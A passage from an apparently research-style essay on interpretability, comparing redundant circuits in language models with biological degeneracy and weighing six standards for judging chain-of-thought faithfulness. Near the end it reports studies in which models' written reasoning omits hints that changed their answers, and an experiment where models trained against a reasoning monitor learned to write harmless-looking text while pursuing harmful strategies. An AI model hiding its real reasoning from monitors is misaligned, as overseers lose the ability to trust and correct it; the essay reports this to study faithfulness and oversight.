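| Yavuz | Two-hop questions, neurons | Which of 12 neurons to patch | Does each change the answer? |

The sharpest conflict, between Bayat Makou and colleagues and Mahale, probably comes mostly from differences in the metric and the quality of the circuits. In the four larger Pythia models, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, whereas many of Mahale's circuits did no better than chance. The task could also matter, since copying follows one simple rule while the name task combines several signals. Running the transfer tests on only the Mahale circuits that do the name task well would help separate these explanations.

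A model with redundant mechanisms still has a definite process. On a given prompt, a network with fixed weights produces one set of activations, which a researcher can record in full. A circuit is a shorter description of that computation, and several short descriptions can fit the same tests. A redundant network can also have a correct circuit. In the two-copy network, that circuit is {A, B}, and the mistake is to insist on choosing between A and B. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, someone who believes that each network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, and until then should report every explanation that fits.

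Better evidence may still leave more than one possible algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same observations. If two algorithms predicted the same result for every possible intervention on a network, no experiment could show that one was right and the other wrong.

An experiment that remains to be done could clarify how the rival circuits in GPT-2 small are related. Researchers could remove the connections that only the first circuit uses, then those that only the second uses, and then both groups together, each time substituting values from similar prompts instead of zeros. If the model failed only when both groups were removed, the groups would be redundant. If removing either group alone made it fail, both would belong to one larger process, which each circuit describes only in part.

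## Degeneracy in biology

When biologists delete a gene or study a patient with a damaged brain area, the function they expected to disappear often remains. They knew of this problem long before anyone ablated an attention head. One common reason is degeneracy, which *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines as the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function or produce the same output.

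The genetic code is the standard example of degeneracy. Cells build proteins from 20 amino acids and specify each with a codon, a group of three genetic letters. There are 61 such codons, so most amino acids have several, and leucine has six. The hormones glucagon and adrenaline are a physiological example, since both raise blood sugar. Adrenaline normally isn't essential for this, but it becomes essential when the body no longer releases enough glucagon, as often happens in type 1 diabetes.

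Biologists usually reserve "redundancy" for identical parts. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, explains that identical parts can replace each other or increase output when demand rises, whereas degenerate parts behave alike only under some conditions. Even codons for the same amino acid can behave differently. Arvind Subramaniam and colleagues found in 2013 that when bacteria ran short of an amino acid, they made protein up to 100 times faster from some of its codons than from others. Redundant pathways in a language model are rarely identical, so biologists would call most of them degenerate, including written reasoning and hidden computation.

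Some neuroscientists distinguish degeneracy from redundancy differently. In *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020) treat being able to lift a cup with either hand as degeneracy, and using both hands when one would do as redundancy.

### Measuring degeneracy

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure in 1999. An experimenter adds random noise to some parts of a system and calculates how much information the output then carries about them:

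MI(S; O) = H(S) + H(O) − H(S, O)

Here S is the set of parts that receive noise, O is the output, and H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. Mutual information (MI) is the same in both directions. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, explain that the noise is what makes it a measure of the parts' effect on the output. For a system X with n parts, the two scores are

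redundancy = Σ MI(one part; O) − MI(X; O)

degeneracy = Σ [average MI(k parts; O) − (k/n) × MI(X; O)]

The first sum runs over the parts and the second over set sizes k from 1 to n. Redundancy is positive when the parts' separate contributions add up to more than the whole system's. Degeneracy is positive when small sets carry more than their proportional share.

Take three switches wired to lamps. A switch that receives noise is equally likely to be in either position, and the others stay where they are:

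| Wiring | MI, one switch | MI, two switches | MI, all three | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Every switch flips the same lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A flips lamp 1, B flips lamp 2, C flips both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, for example, degeneracy is (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1.

A fully redundant system can have high degeneracy. The switches in the second row are interchangeable, yet that row scores as high as the third, where each switch does something different. This contradicts the claim in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) that a fully redundant system has low degeneracy because its parts have no independent effects. For n exact copies, degeneracy is always (n − 1)/2 times the information that the whole system carries, so it is low only when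 that total is low. The degeneracy score therefore can't distinguish copies from overlapping parts without the other columns.

The result also depends on the state of the parts that receive no noise. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two parts is 1. If the part without noise stays at 0, degeneracy is 0.59. If it stays at 1, varying the other part doesn't change the output, and degeneracy is −0.41. Single ablations miss overdetermination for the same reason. Kocaoglu and Alexander got negative values in some of their simulated gene networks, and they say the biological meaning is unclear.

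Their networks had ten genes that switched each other on and off. At first, cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, because isolated genes never changed and the measure can't distinguish a robust gene from a stuck one. When every gene occasionally flipped at random, the score fell as they cut more connections. They also concede that the method is infeasible for larger networks. A hundred on-off parts have about 10³⁰ joint states, and a simulation would have to visit each one at least once. GPT-2 small has more than a hundred attention heads, and their outputs aren't limited to two values.

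### Genes that cells can lose

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Researchers have deleted nearly all of them, one at a time, and fewer than a fifth were essential for growth in a rich laboratory medium. Some genes have a near-copy elsewhere in the genome. Zhenglong Gu and colleagues estimated in 2003 that such a duplicate compensates for the lost gene in at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

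Other genes may not be needed under favorable laboratory conditions. Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) ran more than 1,100 growth tests on the deletion strains, using drugs and other stresses, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one test. A deletion that has no effect under one condition is therefore weak evidence that the gene has a substitute.

Double knockouts are a more direct test. Geneticists compare the growth rate f of a strain that lacks two genes with the rate they would expect if the two losses were unrelated:

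interaction = f(both deleted) − f(first deleted) × f(second deleted)

If deleting either of two genes leaves growth at 95% of normal, the expected rate after deleting both is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the double mutant dies instead, the interaction (observed minus expected growth) is −0.90, and geneticists call the pair synthetically lethal. Michael Costanzo and colleagues (2016) tested about 23 million pairs of yeast genes and found that roughly 550,000 grew worse than expected. Synthetic lethality doesn't prove that two genes can do the same job, because each deletion might weaken a shared process that the cell needs, and the cell might survive one deletion but not both. The same ambiguity arises in language models when the contributions of two pathways must add up to enough to score an answer above its rivals.

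Kocaoglu and Alexander cite work in which deleting more genes restored the function of a damaged metabolic network. Similarly, removing an attention head that suppresses the right answer in a language model can offset the loss of one that supports it.

Sometimes the method used to disable a gene triggers the compensation. In zebrafish, the gene *egfl7* helps blood vessels form. Rossi and colleagues (2015) found that blocking the gene's RNA in embryos caused severe vessel defects, while embryos with a disabling mutation mostly looked normal. Related genes were more active in the mutants but not in the embryos with blocked RNA. El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) traced this kind of response to the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. Mutants that made no such RNA didn't compensate, and their defects were worse.

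Disabling the same gene in two ways can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. The review *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (2019) warns that knockout animals can also be misread because living tissue never stops compensating. A healthy mutant shows what the animal can do without the gene, but is little evidence of what the gene does in an animal that has it.

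### One stomach rhythm from many circuits

A small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters controls the stomach muscles. In one of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire in turn. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated about 20 million versions of the circuit that produces this rhythm, varying the strengths of seven synapses and the properties of the three kinds of neuron. Roughly 400,000 versions, or about 2%, met all 15 criteria taken from recordings of real animals. The synaptic conductances (how readily current flows at a synapse) of these versions ranged over a factor of about 100.

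Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, notes that recordings confirmed the same rhythm in real animals with different circuits. But the parameters cannot take just any values, since 98% of the simulated circuits failed. Paclet and Duprat point out that one synapse was weak in all the working circuits. A later modeling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), found that the rhythm tolerates changes in the connections between neurons better than changes in the neurons themselves.

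This variety makes an average circuit a poor explanation. One animal's rhythm may depend on a strong first synapse and a weak second one, and another's on the reverse. A circuit with the average values, two medium synapses, may not work at all. Researchers therefore build populations of working models and study what they have in common. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, although seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

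Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit under only one condition, so they couldn't tell whether the working versions were interchangeable. Lamont Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed real circuits from different crabs and found that they were not. The relative timing of the neurons held steady up to about 23 °C, but above that it varied much more from animal to animal. At extreme temperatures the rhythm stopped, and it returned when the circuit cooled.

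Powell and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison using the stomach's slower rhythm, the gastric mill rhythm, which Paclet and Duprat describe. Experimenters can start this rhythm by stimulating one neuron or by applying a peptide. The two methods produce similar rhythms through different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affected the two versions differently, even though it acted on the same current in the same neuron in both. Input from a sensory neuron affected both versions similarly.

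Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy depends on the system, the output and the perturbation together, so the two gastric mill circuits are degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input. I don't think the second result shows that the circuits are equivalent, since the hormone result shows that they differ. But the choice of output clearly matters. When feedback from the tendons was removed, a simulated elbow with 12 neurons and two muscles still made smooth movements, though fewer and slower ones, but it lost the three-burst pattern of muscle activity that normally drives fast movements.

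### Brain damage without a deficit

Neuroscientists once hoped to find the brain areas that are necessary and sufficient for a task by combining brain scans with studies of patients. In *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*, Price, Mummery and Moore (1999) asked people to judge similarity of meaning. The task activated left temporal, parietal and inferior frontal areas in healthy people, and damage to the temporal and parietal areas caused problems with meaning.

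Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, explained why brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage can each miss degenerate systems. If a healthy person activates two systems at once, a scan can't show that either alone would have been enough for the task. A patient who has lost only one of them may still perform normally. In the extreme case, a task may have no necessary brain area.

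Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, put the difference into two formulas. If damage strikes two areas independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of a deficit is

both areas needed: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

either area enough: p₁ × p₂

With a 10% chance of damage to each area, the results are 19% and 1%. Real strokes complicate the comparison because one artery often supplies neighboring areas, so damage to them isn't independent.

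They illustrate the second formula with three patients. Two pathways may support reading, one through the parietal cortex and the other through the putamen and insula. Two of the patients had damage to only one pathway and could read, while the third had damage to both and read poorly. Three patients are little evidence, and the third might have read poorly because of the total amount of damage. An earlier brain-scanning study offers some independent support, because healthy readers with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex.

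Noppeney, Friston and Price (2004), in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions*, distinguish several arrangements. One brain may contain two systems that are active together, like redundant mechanisms in language models, or one active system and one latent one, like backup mechanisms. Alternatively, each person may have only one system, but which one varies between people. A group average would hide this difference, so Noppeney, Penny and colleagues (2006), in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, looked for separate clusters of people instead of treating their variation as noise.

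Patients can also compensate for the same loss in different ways. In most models of reading, an area called the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex is essential. *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex* (2012) describes a patient who could still read to some extent after losing it, apparently by using a nearby temporal area. Other studies found low activity there alongside greater reliance on parietal areas or on the right hemisphere.

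Price and Friston recommend alternating between methods to separate an area's normal role from what it can do after damage. Researchers might scan healthy people, then scan patients who can still perform the task despite damage to an area that was active in the first scans, and then look for patients who have also lost the areas revealed by the second scans. The choice of task also matters. Surgeons once thought that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers between the brain's hemispheres, had no effect on behavior. Paclet and Duprat recall that deficits appeared only when researchers tested each hemisphere separately.

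Even careful lesion studies can mislead. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000) simulated damage in a network and applied the usual rules for inferring what each part does. Every rule, including double dissociation, sometimes assigned a function to the wrong part. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs the first of two tasks and another impairs the second.

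### How far the comparison with language models goes

A few AI researchers have borrowed the biological term. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) uses "degenerate knowledge neurons" for groups of neurons in a language model that can express the same fact. Networks also contain redundancy in the biologists' narrower sense. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons.

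The logic of removing parts carries over well from biology to language models, because it doesn't depend on what the parts are made of. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did about twice the damage expected from their separate effects. Sajid and colleagues describe the same pattern in brains, where damage to two areas can cause a larger deficit than the two separate deficits combined.

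The biological explanation for backup mechanisms is a poor guide to why language models have them. Mutation and injury are a normal part of life, so natural selection can favor organisms that survive them. Language models are never ablated in ordinary use, which is why the hydra effect was surprising.

Living systems also change in response to damage or changes in their environment. Neurons can regrow connections, and zebrafish embryos can increase the activity of other genes. Tang and colleagues kept crabs in warm or cold water for at least three weeks, after which the rhythms of the warm-water crabs were more robust to extreme heat. A language model can't change in this way during a single forward pass (one run from input to prediction) because its weights are fixed. Later layers can respond to an ablation only in ways the weights allow, and the response ends when the experimenter restores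 the missing part.

Ablations are easier to interpret than brain lesions in one respect, because a language model's weights don't change during a forward pass. A stroke patient who reads well a year later may be using connections that formed after the stroke. If a model still answers correctly in the same forward pass after an ablation, the mechanism that produced the answer must already have been in its weights, although the intact model may not have used it. This advantage disappears if engineers retrain the model after removing a part, as they often do when compressing it.

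The 400,000 working stomach circuits are different systems that produce the same rhythm, whereas the rival circuits in GPT-2 small all describe one system with one set of weights. A closer counterpart to the stomach circuits would be many networks trained separately on the same task. Paclet and Duprat cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that compares such networks by measuring how far their behavior diverges on inputs unlike those in training.

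## Which pathway written reasoning should be judged against

A chain of thought usually describes one way of reaching the answer. If the model reached the answer in several ways at once, we have to decide which of them the text must match before we can call it faithful. Researchers have used at least six standards, often without separating them:

1. Dominant pathway: the text describes the pathway that contributed most to the answer.
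2. One real pathway: the text describes some pathway that contributed, even if others did too.
3. Full disclosure: the text describes every important pathway.
4. Causal abstraction: the text is a correct higher-level model of the computation.
5. Text as cause: the text itself helped to produce the answer.
6. Graded faithfulness: no single process exists for the text to match, so it can only be more or less faithful, or faithful enough for some purpose.

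Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's low income and postcode, either of which would have been enough. The model writes only that the income is too low. This explanation describes one real pathway but does not meet the standard of full disclosure. It describes the dominant pathway only if income contributed more than the postcode.

### Dominant, real or complete

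Readers mostly want to know what mattered most, so written reasoning about a pathway that added a tenth of a logit would mislead them even if every sentence were true. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a similar idea to the concepts in a question. It measures how much changing a concept changes the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Explanations are more faithful when these two measures match more closely.

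However, the dominant pathway can depend on how dominance is measured. Suppose pathway A adds 3 to the answer's logit, pathway B adds 2, and a backup adds 3 if A fails. A contributes more in the ordinary run, but removing it leaves the logit unchanged because the backup restores the 3, while removing B lowers the logit by 2. Contribution in the ordinary run is the better measure for judging a text, because the text is about that run. This measure still doesn't identify a dominant pathway when two contribute equally.

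Requiring written reasoning to describe just one real pathway avoids this problem and fits the way people talk about causes. "Suzy's stone broke the bottle" sounds true even if Billy's stone hit at the same moment. The standard also rules out entirely made-up reasoning. But it lets a model always give the respectable reason and omit the other one. The rejected applicant might find a better-paid job, apply again, and be rejected for the reason the model left out.

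Requiring an explanation to mention every input would reveal factors the model might otherwise omit, such as a postcode. A common test for omissions is to insert a word into a question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model could pass this test by repeating its whole input, without showing the reader which words mattered. They therefore measured the correlation between how far a word shifted the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned it.

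The two measures can disagree sharply. Llama 2 70B's explanations omitted 24.1% of the words that changed its answers on a set of commonsense questions, compared with 29.3% on a task of comparing two sentences. By this count, the commonsense explanations were better. But the correlation was only 0.083 on the commonsense questions, compared with 0.411 on the sentence task. The commonsense explanations mentioned most inserted words whether they mattered or not.

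In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) later compared 62 models and found the same trade-off. Wordier explanations tended to mention more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of the words that didn't.

Insertion tests that only record changed answers would also miss both the income and the postcode, because either alone is enough for a rejection.

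### Causal abstraction

A text can leave out almost everything a network does and still be correct at a coarser level. The written solution to the triangle problem amounts to a small algorithm for legs a and b:

hypotenuse = √(a² + b²)

perimeter = a + b + hypotenuse

This algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. For example, we can take the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 6 and 8, which is 10, and use it in the problem with legs of 5 and 12. The algorithm then gives 5 + 12 + 10 = 27. In the network, we copy the activations that represent the hypotenuse from the first run to the second and check whether the answer is also 27. If the answers match for every pair of problems, the network and the algorithm have the same counterfactual behavior, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the central insight.

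This is the most precise of the six standards, but it requires researchers to find the part of the network that represents the hypotenuse. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to an alignment, which assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually find the alignment by training a map that rearranges the activations until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm would give.

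Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task correctly. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that leads to it. The map can then work like a lookup table, which identifies the two problems in the swap and supplies an activation that makes the network answer 27. Because the map does the arithmetic in that case, the match is not evidence of how the network does it.

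In their experiments on the name task, a flexible map matched Pythia models with random weights to a simple algorithm in 100% of swaps, even though these models couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the models had been trained. If we allow any map at all, false explanations would therefore pass a causal abstraction test as easily as true ones.

Allowing only linear maps helps but doesn't solve the problem, since the misleading carry that Sutter and colleagues later found in Llama3.1-8B came from a linear map. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

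### Text that causes the answer

Siegel and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the model's answer to depend on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can be faithful only in the explanatory sense.

The text-as-cause standard requires only that the text help produce the answer. It has practical appeal because people can read and edit information that passes through the text. But a text can cause an answer without explaining it. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt with the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. They treat this as a case where the answer doesn't really depend on the reasoning. But the model may well read its answer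 from the copied line, and the text would then help cause the answer without showing that it came from the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's influence passes through text that doesn't mention it. Their hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. With p for the probability of the hinted answer, they calculated:

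direct effect = p(hint, original text) − p(no hint, original text)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted text) − p(no hint, original text)

The model wrote the original text without the hint and the hinted text with it. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the professor hint had a reliable indirect effect on every task. Text can therefore transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the task.

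Comparing the sum of the two effects with the total effect could also reveal redundancy. Suppose that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither the hint nor the hinted text, and 0.9 with both:

| Arrangement | p with hint only | p with hinted text only | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
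| Additive | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Complementary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the routes' separate effects sum to more than the total effect, this suggests redundancy, and a sum below the total suggests that the routes work only together. Logits would be safer than probabilities here, because probabilities level off near 1 and can make additive routes look redundant. The direct effect is also hard to interpret on its own, because the original text usually argues for a different answer. A small direct effect may only mean that the text outweighed the hint.

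### No single process

If many circuits describe the same network equally well, there may be no point in requiring an explanation to match a single process. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) requires only a ranking of explanations by faithfulness. For example, if a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that mentions her singing is more faithful than one that gives another reason, and a good metric should score it higher. The paper creates such pairs by editing the facts stored in models, so experimenters know in advance which explanation is more faithful.

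Ranking explanations works well when one is plainly better. It helps less in the loan example, where one explanation could mention only income and another only the postcode. Each would describe a sufficient cause, so ranking them requires deciding which omission is worse. The purpose of the explanation can settle this, but a developer could then choose the purpose that makes its model look best.

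The case for this standard is also weaker than it looks. A network has only one set of activations on any given run, no matter how many circuits describe it. Whether the model used the postcode doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, though a purpose can determine which facts about the run a text should include.

### Barez and colleagues' four criteria

Barez and colleagues combine several of these standards. They define a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, and they set out four criteria for it:

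- Causal relevance: every step matters. If we can replace a statement with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, not on an unstated motive or hint.
- Completeness: the text discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

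They call all four necessary but also say that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly. Those statements conflict, and the second seems right, because a report that accurately describes a model's logical error is faithful.

They also describe a weaker standard, the causal chain of thought. Each written step must correspond to activations that measurably affect later steps and the answer, but the text may omit other pathways. This standard applies the one-real-pathway standard to every step. They consider such a text partly transparent but not necessarily faithful, because a faithful text must also include all the important pathways.

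Their argument from redundancy is that transformers compute in parallel, while text is sequential. They claim that one narrative can capture at most one of the simultaneous pathways, so it will typically omit others that influenced the answer. They add that when an experimenter removes a written step, another pathway can still produce the same answer. In their view, the removed step then fails the test of causal relevance.

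#### The square root of 144

Barez and colleagues give the example of √144, which a model might solve by remembering that 12 × 12 = 144, applying a square-root algorithm and matching the problem to similar ones, all at the same time. They write that when Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought, the model still answered 12.

The paper they cite, by Lanham and colleagues, reports no such experiment. The researchers cut the reasoning text short, added mistakes to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots, but they didn't delete single steps and keep the rest. Their example is 5! = 120, and keeping only the first line of the text changes the answer from 120 to 50. The √144 example is therefore hypothetical. The general claim doesn't depend on it, because later studies did delete single sentences and often found no change in the answer.

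#### Problems with the argument

A sequential text can describe more than one pathway. A model could write, "I recognize the 5-12-13 triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the same result." If models rarely write this way, it may be because of their training or because they can't report all the pathways they use.

The argument also treats backups like pathways that were active all along. Barez and colleagues cite the hydra effect to explain why deleting a step often changes nothing. But a dormant backup did not help cause the answer, so written reasoning can leave it out without omitting a cause.

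### Unfaithful or only incomplete

When deleting a written step leaves the answer unchanged, the step may have had no effect, been one of several causes, or been the only active cause, with a backup that took over after the deletion. The text is unfaithful only in the first case. Barez and colleagues' test of causal relevance cannot distinguish these cases because it is a version of the but-for test, which checks whether the answer would have changed without the step. Elsewhere in their paper, they allow that steps can be causally relevant if they have measurable effects on the conclusion, even when the model also used a shortcut. That rule is better, and it implies that redundancy alone makes a text incomplete but not unfaithful.

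Zaman and Srivastava also argue that critics mistake incomplete chains of thought for unfaithful ones. In their main tests, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. So some chains that omitted the hint were still helping to produce the answer.

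Their other evidence for incompleteness is weaker. They had each model write many chains of thought for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but it stayed below 50% for two other small models. It barely rose with two other kinds of hint. They argue that a steady rise fits incomplete reporting but not faithfulness that occurs at random. But any fixed chance of mentioning the hint produces such a rise. If each text mentioned it at random 13% of the time, the chance for 16 texts would be

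1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

The measurements are also rough. Only 36% of the texts that the AI judge flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it. A mention of the hint in one text also doesn't make another text complete.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that an omission may occur because the model used several pathways and described only one, or because it used a single pathway and described only part of it. Their measure can't distinguish the two cases.

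Some omissions are harmless. If a text works out the hypotenuse correctly but leaves out that the model also remembered the 13, a reader can still use the text to check the perimeter. The same kind of omission matters a great deal to the rejected applicant.

### Three cases under six standards

We can compare the standards on three cases from earlier sections: Haiku's claim that it carried the one in 36 + 59, the sentence "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin", and a written step whose deletion changes nothing. To get definite verdicts on the Dallas sentence, we assume that the written "Texas" adds 4 to the logit of "Austin", the direct association with Dallas adds 2, and the highest-scoring alternative has a logit of 1.

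| Standard | "Carry the one" | "Texas, so Austin" | Step whose deletion changes nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant pathway | Fails | Passes | Passes only if it contributed more than any other route |
| One real pathway | Fails, except for the part about 6 + 9 | Passes | Passes unless it was idle |
| Full disclosure | Fails | Fails, because it omits the association | Passes only if no other important route was active |
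| Causal abstraction | Fails unless some internal state acts as the carry | Passes if we swap the state, fails if we remove it | Passes only if changing its value changes the answer to match |
| Text as cause | Fails, because it came after the answer | Passes | Passes unless it was idle |
| Graded faithfulness | Low | High but incomplete | Unknown |

The standards lead to nearly the same verdict on the carry, and the remaining doubt is factual. If researchers found a state in Haiku that acts as a carry, several verdicts would change, but the verdict on whether the text is a cause would not.

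The standards give different verdicts on the Dallas sentence even though we have assumed all the relevant facts. Under causal abstraction, the verdict also depends on the intervention. If we replace Texas with California, the answer changes to "Sacramento", as the sentence implies it should. If we remove Texas without replacing it, the answer stays "Austin", which the sentence gives us no reason to expect. Researchers who test causal abstractions usually swap values rather than remove them, so they could easily miss the association.

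Some of the verdicts also depend on the strength of the association. If the association added 5 points instead of 2, the sentence would no longer describe the dominant pathway and would also fail the swap test, but it would still describe one real pathway and still be a cause.

Choosing a standard for the deleted step doesn't help until we know what the step did in the original run. Lanham and colleagues say their own work has the same limit, because they had no separate way to find out how the model really reasoned.

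### Choosing a standard for a purpose

Debugging calls for written reasoning that discloses every pathway that contributed to the answer, because a repair can fail if one is omitted. If an engineer corrects a wrong fact that the text mentions, a direct association that the text omits may still produce the wrong answer. Even a complete account may not be enough, since a dormant backup can take over once the engineer removes the active pathway, and a faithful account of the original run need not mention that backup. A causal abstraction that researchers have tested with removals as well as swaps would be more useful than a written account.

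Many researchers already use chains of thought in this way. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. About 22% of the papers relied on the text as an account of the model's computation, for example by reading it to diagnose errors. The share was 40% among 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are approximate, since human ratings of a sample of 100 papers came within one level of GPT-4o's, on a five-level scale, 80% of the time.

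We can directly measure whether an explanation helps predict a model's behavior on new inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from 18 models. Other models that were given these explanations made 11% to 37% fewer errors in predicting the explaining models' answers to similar questions, although about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

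**Assigning responsibility** also requires disclosing all the causes that operated in the decision, but only those. The rejected applicant should learn that both income and postcode caused the rejection. Neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns each a responsibility of 1/2. If the postcode had been a dormant backup, it wouldn't have caused this rejection. It would still be a reason to object to the model, because the model might use it to reject someone with a higher income.

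One objection is that we don't hold people to this standard, since they also give reasons that differ from their real ones. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence. They add that training can teach models to hide their objectives, and that we can legitimately inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts.

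Supervising reasoning steps during training works only if the text helps cause the answer. If developers reward good steps that the model doesn't use, they may improve the text without changing the computation behind the answer. If the text is one of several causes, the same training could make the model rely more on computation that bypasses the text. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalized bad behavior that a monitor found in the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies.

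A model rewarded for full disclosure could learn to mention every hint whether or not it used it, or to repeat the whole question, as in Siegel and colleagues' example. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training might come to reward mentions of hints instead of accurate reports of what influenced the answer. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping tests of the hidden route out of the reward and using them only to check, after training, whether the model still relies on the text.
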